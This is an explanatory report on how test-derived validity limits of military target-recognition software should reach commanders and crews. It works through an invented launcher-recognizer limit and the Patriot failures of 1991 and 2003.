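# How the validated limits of targeting models reach rules of engagement and mission orders

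## What a validity limit is, and the documents it would have to pass through

A targeting model, or recognizer, is software that assigns an object in sensor data to a target class such as "tank" or "missile launcher". Some recognizers similarly assign people in a dataset to a class. Older recognizers apply rules that engineers wrote by hand, while most newer ones are neural networks, which derive their rules from labeled examples. Armed forces use recognizers to search imagery, draw an operator's attention to an object and, in some weapons, select the target.

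Before a force issues such a model, testers run it on objects whose identity they already know and count the errors. The resulting error rates hold only under conditions like those of the test. A validity limit is a statement of those conditions. Engineers also use the term "operational design domain", which comes from automated driving. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition of it as the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". This differs slightly from a validity limit, which covers only what tests have shown, because a designer can declare a domain that nobody has tested.

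The commanders who order attacks and the crews who carry them out most need to know the limit, but they work far from the test range and take their instructions from other documents. Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives in which a competent authority specifies when, where, how and against whom its forces may use force. A mission order gives one unit its task, area, times and constraints for one operation. How a finding about camera angle, for example, could get into either document is an open practical question that predates machine learning. It arose after the Patriot air-defense system failed at Dhahran in 1991, and again after Patriot attacks on allied aircraft in 2003. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes one of the 2003 attacks, in which the system misidentified a British Tornado as an incoming missile.

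### What validation measures

Recognition has two steps. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of target recognition from radar images, calls them detection and classification. Detection finds the places in an image where a target may be, and classification names the class. Assigning an object to the wrong class is a misclassification.

Validation compares the model's answers with the known ones and yields two basic rates:

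- detection rate = targets that the model calls targets ÷ all targets in the test
- false alarm rate = non-targets that the model calls targets ÷ all non-targets in the test

When there are several target classes, testers add a table showing how often the model mistakes each type for each of the others. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Dudgeon (1998) already treated these three measures as the usual ones.

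The word "validation" can be misleading. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, uses "validation dataset" to mean data that developers use to tune a model while building it. Good results on that data are weak evidence of how the model will perform in the field. The relevant evidence comes from results on an "independent test dataset", which testers withhold from the developers and which must include examples unlike the training data.

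Both rates depend on the operating conditions, meaning the state of target, sensor and surroundings at the time of use. Ross, McGinnis and colleagues (2016), in *ATR performance modeling concepts*, describe performance models that take operating conditions as their input and return probabilities of what the recognizer will output. On this view a recognizer has no single detection rate. It has one rate D(c) for each set of conditions c, and the published figure is an average,

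D = Σ w(c) · D(c),

where w(c) is the share of test images taken under conditions c. Suppose that a model detects 96% of targets on dry ground and 70% on snow, and that three quarters of the test images show dry ground. The report will give 89.5%, and a unit that fights in January will get 70%. If the unit meets conditions that had no share in the test at all, the formula has no value to offer.

Many things about a target can change, and its background varies even more. Dudgeon mentions open hatches, fuel drums, toolboxes and canvas covers on trucks, as well as vehicles parked close together or next to buildings. In radar images, a shift of a few degrees in viewing angle alters the grainy pattern over the target even when its outline hardly changes.

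### What happens outside the tested conditions

In a much-repeated example from 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental recognizer for surface-to-surface missiles. Its developers first had it look for a single missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. They then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. On the second sensor's data, the recognizer was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

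The 90% in that title was the software's confidence in its own answers, not a test result. Simpson found it more worrying than the low accuracy because the output didn't indicate that anything was wrong. The story is weak evidence because Simpson gave no count of images, and because the sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to angle alone. It also shows how quickly conditions are lost in retelling. In a later Military Times account, the program scored 25% "in real conditions", with no mention of the second sensor or the steeper view.

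Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, provides better measurements. The study trained a modern network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images and varied one condition at a time. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Changing the scene lowered accuracy more. A network that scored 96.8% on the kinds of ground in its training images scored 22.8% on new ones.

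Part of the reason is that the network had relied on the ground around the vehicle. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image, a network still identified the right type 63.3% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing. This reliance reduced accuracy on new scenes, where blanking out the ground instead raised it from 22.8% to 30.8%. A larger model, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did not solve the problem.

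Shaya also tested a reference library that covers most vehicle types at a given angle but lacks a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network labeled 89.5% of the images of missing types as a type that the library did cover. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, which slightly overstates the result, because the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores, and the network had to pick one of the 40 types, with no option to answer "unknown". Even so, an operator would see a plausible name for a known vehicle.

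These results come from one preprint that used public images of civilian vehicles, with a few hundred training images per type. A military recognizer trained on far more data may score higher, so the percentages do not carry over to fielded weapons. The pattern probably does, and official guidance reflects this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists, among the main difficulties in testing these systems, that black-box or AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

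*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who keep adjusting a model until it does well in one validation region, such as temperate Europe, may make it worse elsewhere, even in terrain that its training data included. The paper reports no measurement of this effect. If the argument is right, a list of the environments in the training data is a poor substitute for a list of the environments in the test.

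### A validity limit written out

The following limit is invented. It concerns a recognizer that finds truck-mounted rocket launchers in infrared video from a drone.

- Model: launcher recognizer, software version 4.2, with the drone's standard infrared camera.
- Target types: launcher types A and B, tubes lowered, no camouflage net.
- Sensor angle: 30 to 50 degrees below the horizontal, at a distance of 2 to 5 km.
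- Background: open farmland and unpaved roads, no more than three other vehicles within 50 m.
- Weather: no rain, snow or fog; air temperature 5 to 30 °C.
- Error rates inside these conditions: the model detected 368 of 400 launchers (92%) and called 54 of 1,800 other vehicles launchers (3%).
- Outside these conditions: not tested.

"Not tested" means that no figure exists for the model's performance in a town. It is not evidence that the model fails there, or that it does only slightly worse.

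Test scores need careful interpretation even inside the limit. Five conditions with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, which 400 images of launchers cannot cover, so the testers presumably sampled some combinations and assumed the model would perform similarly on the rest. That assumption can be wrong. A network that Shaya trained at angles of 15 and 60 degrees scored 72.6% at those angles but only about 57% at 30 and 45 degrees. A developer who had tested only at 15 and 60 degrees would have reported 72.6% for the whole range.

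A commander will ask how likely it is that an object the model calls a launcher really is one. Testers call this precision, and neither error rate measures it. In the invented test it was 87%, because launchers made up 400 of the 2,200 vehicles. On a road with 1,000 vehicles of which 50 are launchers, the same model would produce about 46 correct calls and 28 or 29 false ones, a precision of 62%. With five launchers among the 1,000, precision falls to about 13%. The model, camera and weather are the same in all three cases, so how common launchers are is itself an operating condition, and the limit above omits it.

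It also omits what the model is used for. A 3% false alarm rate may be tolerable when an analyst checks every output, but not when a weapon acts on those outputs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly argues that confidence in headquarters software should be tied to a specific role under stated assumptions.

### From the test report to the crew

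Suppose that a force adopts this recognizer. The test report records what the testers did and found, so it can state the limit in full. Officials then make the fielding decision, which settles whether to issue the equipment and on what terms. Their requirement might be "detects at least 90% of launchers", which 92% satisfies. The fielding decision may therefore reduce the seven entries to "requirement met", with the conditions in an annex.

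The manual tells crews how to operate the equipment and what they must not do with it. The weather entry could become a prohibition, a caution or a paragraph of background in the manual. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are published guidance on how a unit uses its equipment. They might advise crews to approach a suspected launcher from a certain height.

A planning tool is software that staff use to work out routes, heights and sensor settings before a flight. Such a tool can easily convert the angle entry into a height, because height above the target equals distance times the sine of the angle. At a distance of 3 km, 30 to 50 degrees means flying roughly 1,500 to 2,300 m above the target. The tool can reject a route outside that band, but it can do little with the entry "no camouflage net".

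So far the limit has moved among the people who buy and support equipment. ROE come down the chain of command instead, and they usually cover a whole campaign. They are unlikely to name a software version, but they could require a second source of identification before anyone attacks an object that the recognizer has identified. The mission order is narrower and could confine the search to farmland west of a river, during hours when dry weather is forecast. The crew brief comes last, shortly before departure, and tells the crew what they have to do and what to watch for. By then the limit may have become one sentence, such as "don't rely on it over the town".

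US guidance covers the start of this route more fully than its end. The Department of Defense requires a program's test strategy to include model cards, short documents that describe a model's performance under various conditions and its limitations. But a test strategy is written for testers and program managers, and a crew has little reason to read it. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) tried to reach further along the route in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy. They collected 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems and recommended that the Department write checklists based on them into doctrine and operational planning. One group of questions concerns whether a mission's length or area invalidates the earlier risk assessment.

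### Four questions about any such channel

A manual, an order or a planning tool can each carry a validity limit well or badly. Four questions help to tell which.

1. Can the user observe the condition in time? A drone crew knows its viewing angle at every moment, and Shaya suggests using this: compute the gap to the nearest angle in the library and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. Whether a launcher has its tubes lowered is harder, since the crew would have to recognize the launcher first, and that is the task they gave to the model.
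2. Does the statement reach the person who decides? That person may be a pilot, a battery commander or a general in another country, depending on who holds the authority to permit the attack. A limit in the pilot's manual does little if the general decides.
3. Does it bind? A prohibition in an order and a remark in an annex can contain the same words, and a commander in a hurry will treat them differently. It also matters who may waive the limit, and whether that person has to record the reason.
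4. Who corrects it? The invented limit applies to version 4.2. An update to the software, a new type of launcher or a run of errors in the field can each make it wrong, and somebody then has to learn of the change, test again and replace the old statement in every document that repeats it.

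## The 1991 Patriot failure at Dhahran: a warning without a number

On the evening of 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that US forces were using as a barracks. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded about 100. Alpha Battery, a Patriot unit assigned to protect Dhahran's air base, never fired at the missile. The battery's computer had an arithmetic fault that grew worse the longer it ran. The Army office that maintained the software had received data showing the fault two weeks before the attack. Four days before the attack, the office warned Patriot users about long run times but did not tell them how long was too long.

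The failure was a timing fault in tracking, not a classification error, and the software was hand-written, with no learned model. Running time was still an operating condition, however, and the Army had enough data to give a numerical limit for it.

### How a clock error became a tracking error

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and about eight launchers. When the radar finds an object that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next. The range gate is the patch of sky around that predicted position. On the next look, the system processes only radar returns from inside the gate, and an object found there counts as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system discards the returns from the real missile.

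*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, gives the fullest account of how the gate ended up in the wrong place. Skeel (1992) supplied the arithmetic in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. The error built up in four steps.

1. The clock counted tenths of a second since start-up, as a whole number. After 100 hours the count stood at 3,600,000.
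2. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary notation has no exact form for 0.1, just as decimal notation has none for one third. The computer's registers held 24 bits, so it cut the number off and used 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million.
3. Each converted time was therefore too small by running time × 2⁻²⁰. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, that comes to 0.3433 seconds.
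4. The range gate shifted by the missile's speed times this error. At 2,000 m/s, the shift after 100 hours was 687 m.

The third step doesn't fully explain the fourth. A tracking computer needs the interval between two radar pulses, and if both times carry the same error, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. According to Skeel, programmers adapting Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, so the accumulated error stayed in the result. Skeel doesn't name a source for this, but GAO's account leaves out the subtraction and is incomplete without something of the kind.

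Time since start-up was an odd quantity to use. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, notes that it has no physical bearing on where a missile is heading, and that the time since the current radar scan began would have worked. Even a crew that understood missiles well would have had no reason to suspect that the time since the last restart mattered.

### The limit that the data implied

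GAO calculated how far the gate would shift after different periods of continuous running.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts assume a missile flying at about 2,000 m/s. That fits the 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second that Davis gave in testimony to Congress (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992) for the Al-Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Scud.

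Data the Army received from Israel showed that a Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the system reaches that limit after 8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours. On the same figures, the gate was about 275 m across, so after 100 hours its center was about two and a half gate widths away from the missile.

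The 20-hour figure was an extrapolation from a single observation. It was a good one because the cause was known and the error grew linearly, though a single observation would normally be a weak basis for a limit. GAO found that Army officials had not made this extrapolation.

### From the Israeli data to the attack

- 11 February: the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received the Israeli data.
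- 16 February: the office released software that corrected the time calculation.
- 21 February: the office sent Patriot users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, so that the target would be offset, and that a software change was on its way.
- 25 February: the Scud struck at 8:32 in the evening.
- 26 February: the corrected software arrived in Dhahran.

Army officials blamed the ten days between release and arrival on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobby group, the software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, then took two more days to cross Saudi Arabia.

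The sources disagree about whether the Army sent a warning. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on internal Army papers, reports that the Army sent no alert bulletins to operators in the field. GAO, which interviewed the Project Office and finished its review some months later, describes the message of 21 February in detail, and its account is probably more reliable. Neither source establishes whether anyone in Alpha Battery read the message.

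Alpha Battery's run of about 100 hours ended on the evening of 25 February, so it must have begun around the afternoon of the 21st, the day of the message. It passed 20 hours at about noon on the 22nd, and for more than three days after that the battery could not have tracked a Scud. The crew had little chance to find this out. Iraq fired two Scuds at the Dhahran area on 23 February, but one flew on a path that threatened nothing and the other broke up in flight, according to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*.

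### An order in one line

Turning the computer off and on again set the clock to zero and removed the error. This took 60 to 90 seconds. An order based on what the Project Office knew on 11 February could have read:

*Restart the weapons control computer at least every 8 hours, one battery at a time; after 20 hours without a restart, Patriot cannot track Scuds.*

The shift had been measured at eight hours of running time, well before the calculated point of failure. Restarting one battery at a time matters because a battery can't detect missiles while its computer is off. Six batteries protected the airfields and seaports of Dhahran, so others might have covered the gap. A 90-second restart every 8 hours puts a battery out of action about 0.3% of the time. Installing new software put it out of action for at least an hour or two, and crews had to wait for the software to arrive. If Alpha Battery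 had restarted an hour before the attack, the shift would have been 7 m.

The crew could have followed such an order with a wristwatch. But a crew could not tell from "very long run times" whether 12, 24 or 100 hours was safe, or from "offset" that the system would stop tracking altogether. GAO mentions no instruction in the message to restart, and the Seattle Times reports that the Army's follow-up memos did not mention any need for periodic shutdowns.

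Even with a figure, the message would not have been binding, because the Project Office maintained the software but did not command the batteries. Its message had nothing like the force of an operating limit in an aircraft's flight manual, so somebody in the chain of command, perhaps at the brigade in Saudi Arabia, would have had to reissue it as an order. An officer can turn "every 8 hours" into an order, but it is hard to see how one could do that with "very long".

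### Why the Project Office gave no figure

Army officials told GAO that they had regarded the Israeli experience as atypical. They assumed other users were not running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time, let alone long enough for Patriot to fail to track targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

The assumption dated from Patriot's original role. Engineers had designed the system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe, where a battery would stay in one place for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, commanders generally put batteries in permanent positions to guard cities, ports and air bases against missiles that could come at any hour, but the office was still reasoning from the earlier pattern of use. Ladkin notes that GAO doesn't report whether the system's written requirements ever specified a maximum running time.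 If they did not, the limit existed only as a belief about what crews normally did.

That belief had some basis. The Seattle Times reports that crews usually shut their computers down briefly after several hours, without knowing that this helped. The habit would have hidden the fault at most sites. The Patriot program office wrote that "no significance was given this change", because nobody had seen a related tracking problem. An internal Army memo of 20 February listed the correction among several software improvements, and the technicians considered the others more important.

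The officials deserve some credit for finding the cause and releasing a correction within five days, during a war, while adapting the system to a missile it had never faced. But they treated the limit as a defect that new software would soon remove, so they gave little thought to the crews who would have to use the old software until then.

### The recorders that US commanders declined

The Israeli observation was the only one the Army had because US forces were not recording data. Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders decided against them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders attached recorders to some of their batteries and passed the data to the US Army.

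The Israeli recordings were enough to reveal the fault, although there were not many of them. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes them as few and late in the war, and reports finding no equivalent from Saudi Arabia. Crews there could print some tracking data by pressing a button, but did not do so routinely.

The commanders reasonably feared an unplanned shutdown, which could be fatal while a Scud was descending. A planned restart at a quiet moment did not carry the same risk. Less obviously, the lack of recordings meant that no American battery could show how its performance changed with running time, and that after the war the Army could not show how well Patriot had worked.

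### Whether a working battery would have stopped the missile

The Army at first claimed that Patriot had stopped almost every Scud at which a crew fired one or more interceptors. Sullivan and colleagues report that the official success rate fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% that May and 59% in April 1992. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* gives the Army's final figure as 52%, with high confidence in only 25%. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a separate review, found strong evidence of success, such as a fallen Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9% of cases. GAO could not say what had happened in most of the others.

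Postol (1992), in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, studied television footage and counted roughly 25 clear misses, most by hundreds of meters. He inferred a success rate possibly below 10% and perhaps zero. Peter Zimmerman replied that a Scud travels about 35 m between two frames of video, so a successful intercept will look late on video. That could explain an apparent miss of tens of meters, but hardly one of several hundred. Zimmerman also objected, with Stein and Kantelis of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that Postol's criteria for failure made it almost impossible for an intercept to count as a success. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists, examined the technical objections to the video analysis and found most of them unconvincing, but they did not estimate a success rate themselves. The Army's studies remained classified.

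The dispute matters for Dhahran because Al-Hussein missiles tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere. Joe DeAntona, who had commanded another Patriot battery at Dhahran, recalled in an interview for *Scud Buster* (Davis, 2021) that the system treated each large piece as an incoming missile, and that crews fired at all of them because they could not tell which was the warhead. The Scud of 25 February also broke up, so a freshly restarted Alpha Battery might well have tracked it, fired, and hit a fuel tank instead of the warhead.

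Even the cause remains somewhat uncertain. The Army's investigators called the software fault only the most likely explanation, while GAO, which checked the program code and repeated the key calculations, was more confident. The battalion's commander, watching a monitor in his bunker, saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking the missile, which is consistent with the software fault but also with other faults.

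Nobody can claim that a one-line order to reboot every 8 hours would have saved the 28 people killed, but the order was still worth sending. Each reboot would have taken 90 seconds and kept the battery able to track the missile, giving it some chance of stopping it, whether 9% or 59%, instead of none.

### What carries over to a learned model

Patriot's error depended only on running time and grew linearly with it, so a single measurement at 8 hours was enough to calculate the 20-hour limit. A learned recognizer's errors follow no such rule, as Shaya's scores between the trained viewing angles showed, so testers have to measure its limit directly. New software may also move that limit without removing it.

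The way knowledge was split does carry over to targeting models. The Project Office knew how the error grew but guessed how crews used the system, and the crews had no idea that the error existed. The misclassifications of 2003 had a different technical cause, but there too, people other than the crews knew of the fault. A warning without a figure works only if its writer guesses the reader's habits correctly. Engineers who pictured a few hours in a German field may have thought 20 hours very long, while a crew that had guarded an air base around the clock for weeks may not have. A note that the invented launcher recognizer "may perform worse in cold weather" would fail in the same way, because crews from Norway and Texas will disagree about what is cold, whereas "tested from 5 to 30 °C" means the same to both.

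## The Patriot fratricides of 2003: test findings that did not reach the crews

Patriot was used in war again in March 2003, when a US-led coalition invaded Iraq. It did far better against ballistic missiles than in 1991. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an independent committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, batteries fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or casualties. But between 23 March and 2 April, Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. Armed forces call a mistaken attack on their own side or an ally a fratricide.

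Both times, the computer displayed a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. Testers had seen Patriot make this kind of mistake for about ten years, while the Army taught the crews to trust the system. Patriot's classifier used hand-written rules, but learned recognizers also misclassify objects.

### The loss of the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 5,500 m.

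The battery that fired was watching for ballistic missiles. Its screen showed an object flying straight at the battery, marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The crew tried identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange in which a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers a query from the ground or another aircraft. They got no answer and fired in self-defense. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a British board of inquiry, concluded that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement in force.

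Sources differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British summary gives about one minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a study for the US Army, gives less than 10 seconds. Neither explains where its count begins, so the two figures may cover different parts of the same event. A crew with a minute can query the aircraft again or wait to see whether it turns, but ten seconds leaves time for little except following a preset rule. The board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

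### Criteria for every missile in the world

Patriot recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles had to cover the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad. The Tornado met them as it descended toward its base. The board considered that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

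The real criteria are secret, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose one country's missile approaches at 250 m/s and another's at 900 m/s. Criteria that cover both missiles will also cover a jet descending at 260 m/s. If the enemy has only the faster missile, a crew can raise the minimum speed to 800 m/s, which excludes the jet but still covers every missile the crew is likely to meet.

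Narrow criteria are also risky, because if intelligence about the enemy's weapons is wrong, the system may fail to recognize a missile that is about to destroy its radar. Generic criteria are a defensible starting point for equipment that the Army may send anywhere, provided that someone narrows them on arrival. In the MIT master's thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) finds that the battalion headquarters above the battery gave no instruction to narrow them. The crew could have entered tighter criteria by hand at their control station. McCarthy relied largely on the published British and American summaries, which do not record whether anyone at battalion had better figures to send.

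This condition would have been easy to pass on because it was a software setting. Once someone had entered it, the crew would not have needed to remember it or judge whether it applied.

### Safeguards that depended on one another

The ROE allowed the battery to fire in self-defense at an anti-radiation missile. The board judged the ROE not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft from being misclassified and then attacked. A rule that permits fire at a class of object can be no more reliable than the classification, so any limit on the classifier's reliability also limited the reliability of the ROE.

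The missing IFF reply was weak evidence that the target was a missile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply either. The computer also already counted the lack of a reply among its criteria, so the missing reply added little to the computer's classification, even though it seemed to the crew to be independent confirmation.

The Tornado's transponder almost certainly had a fault. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission, and thought a power failure was the most likely cause. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start. The navigator checked the switches at the right times, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. A crew unaware of the fault had no reason to use the procedure for returning without IFF. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

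All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted mode called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. It may have mattered less than the other factors, because a transponder without power would probably not have responded in either mode.

The battery lacked the codes at least partly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery, and it had no data link to show what other radars detected. McCarthy doubts that the crew could have checked the target over that relay in the time available.

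The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but the planners who set them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. McCarthy describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives. The standard route thus made aircraft fly in a way that the classifier could mistake for a missile's flight. An air headquarters in Saudi Arabia managed the airspace, while a land headquarters in Kuwait commanded the batteries, and the liaison officers between them did not prevent the conflict between the route and the batteries.

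An order could have applied this limit through a control measure, which is a boundary in space or time that permits or restricts fire or movement. The Defense Science Board later recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. A crew ordered not to fire into such a corridor without further confirmation would not need to know why the classifier fails on a diving jet.

### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic engagement mode, in which a weapon system fires on objects that meet preset criteria unless a person stops it, but no battery could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

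On 2 April, Lt. Nathan White was flying his jet back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official account, from a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command center, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also identified the jet as a missile. The reports made all three groups of operators more confident that it was one, and the center ordered the launch of two missiles.

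Hawley gives a different account, in which the computer reported a false ballistic missile track that investigators later attributed to interference between radars. The tactical director at the command center ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed target, found no missile there, and locked on to the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, similarly describes false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks", that could appear when Patriot radars positioned close together tracked the same aircraft.

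The two versions are partly compatible, because a ghost track near a real aircraft could have looked like one missile to all three groups. They conflict over whether the director meant to fire. Hawley had worked on the Army's follow-up and knew the system well, but he was writing fourteen years later. The official summary doesn't explain how the operators came to mistake the aircraft for a missile. The Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes.

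On either account, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake. If Hawley is right, the precaution taken after the Tornado was shot down also introduced a new danger, because "ready" had become an order to fire and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

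### How often Patriot was wrong

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were fratricides. *Machine Failing* gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. The additional incident was on 25 March, when a US F-16 pilot found a Patriot battery's radar tracking him, took it for an enemy's and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Patriot did not fire in that incident, so Hawley's count better measures how often its launches were mistaken.

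The error was rare relative to the amount of air traffic. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, and noted that with some 60 batteries in the field, even very unlikely failures could be expected. Its summary describes Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited by design to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never mounted.

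### What testers already knew

In 2004 the general commanding the Army's air defense center asked Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, how the Army had got into this position. Hawley's 2007 study reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify the objects it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and information about it did not enter operator training, tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), or units' standing procedures. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic or anti-radiation missile.

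The study names no individual test, but two news reports published soon after the war support the claim that there had been warnings. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites official reports and confirmations. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* draws on an internal Army briefing and on Philip Coyle, who directed the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001.

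- Early 1990s: Patriot had "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests, as a Pentagon report of 1996 put it. Joint tests in the same period found that air defenses had trouble communicating when they tried to tell friend from foe.
- 1995: Coyle reported that the services' weapon systems used different message formats, terms and methods for matching one another's tracks.
- 1997, 2000 and 2002: Patriot units with simulated missiles had friendly-fire problems in exercises. In one case, real missiles would have destroyed four F-16s flying in formation.
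- Before the 2003 war: exercises and tests in Southwest Asia showed that electronic methods positively identified too few aircraft. Queries from the ground sometimes overloaded the transponders.

These findings concern different faults. A failed IFF query leaves a crew without proof that an aircraft is friendly, while a misclassification shows them the aircraft as a missile. The Tornado was shot down because both faults occurred together. A useful warning would have had to cover that combination, but most of the published findings deal with identification in general.

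No public source gives the rate of misclassification or the speeds, heights and angles at which it occurred. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, as are the reports of the inquiries that Hawley read. An outsider therefore cannot write a validity limit for Patriot like the one for the invented launcher recognizer, and it is unclear whether the Army had enough data to write one. Without those details, a warning that Patriot sometimes fired at friendly aircraft would have been as hard to act on as the 1991 warning about "very long run times."

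### A limit that the Army once had

One early restriction did reach the users. Hawley recalls in *Patriot Wars* that when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a missile defense system of the early 1970s designed to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where objects are much easier to confuse. Hawley's studies at the time supported the argument that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft.

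In 1991 Iraq's Scuds left Patriot crews too little time to use the semi-automatic mode, so they switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of near-fratricides, but no incident forced the Army to reconsider, and Patriot's apparent success made automatic mode respectable. The old restriction no longer suited the mission, but the Army did not replace it with a narrower one, such as permitting automatic fire only where no friendly aircraft could be.

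Hawley warned against this course in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. He recalls that after the war a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything. This is his own recollection of being proved right. The paper also generalized from research on automation and did not include measurements of Patriot, which a program manager in 1992 could fairly have asked for.

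### Operators as the remedy

Hawley found that the Army assumed operators could compensate for known classification faults. Nobody tested this assumption. Testers could have shown trained crews a mixture of real missiles and misclassified aircraft at realistic speed, and counted how often they correctly held fire. Evaluations instead relied on questionnaires and interviews, which are a poor way to find weaknesses that operators do not know about.

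When operators performed badly in tests, officials tended to call it an isolated training issue that someone could fix later. Like the Project Office in 1991, they were relying on a guess about the crews. Hawley found that most of these training issues were never addressed.

The crews' training made them less likely to compensate, because it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Army's own inquiry criticized the training as "rote drills", and the British board found that it had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the controls.

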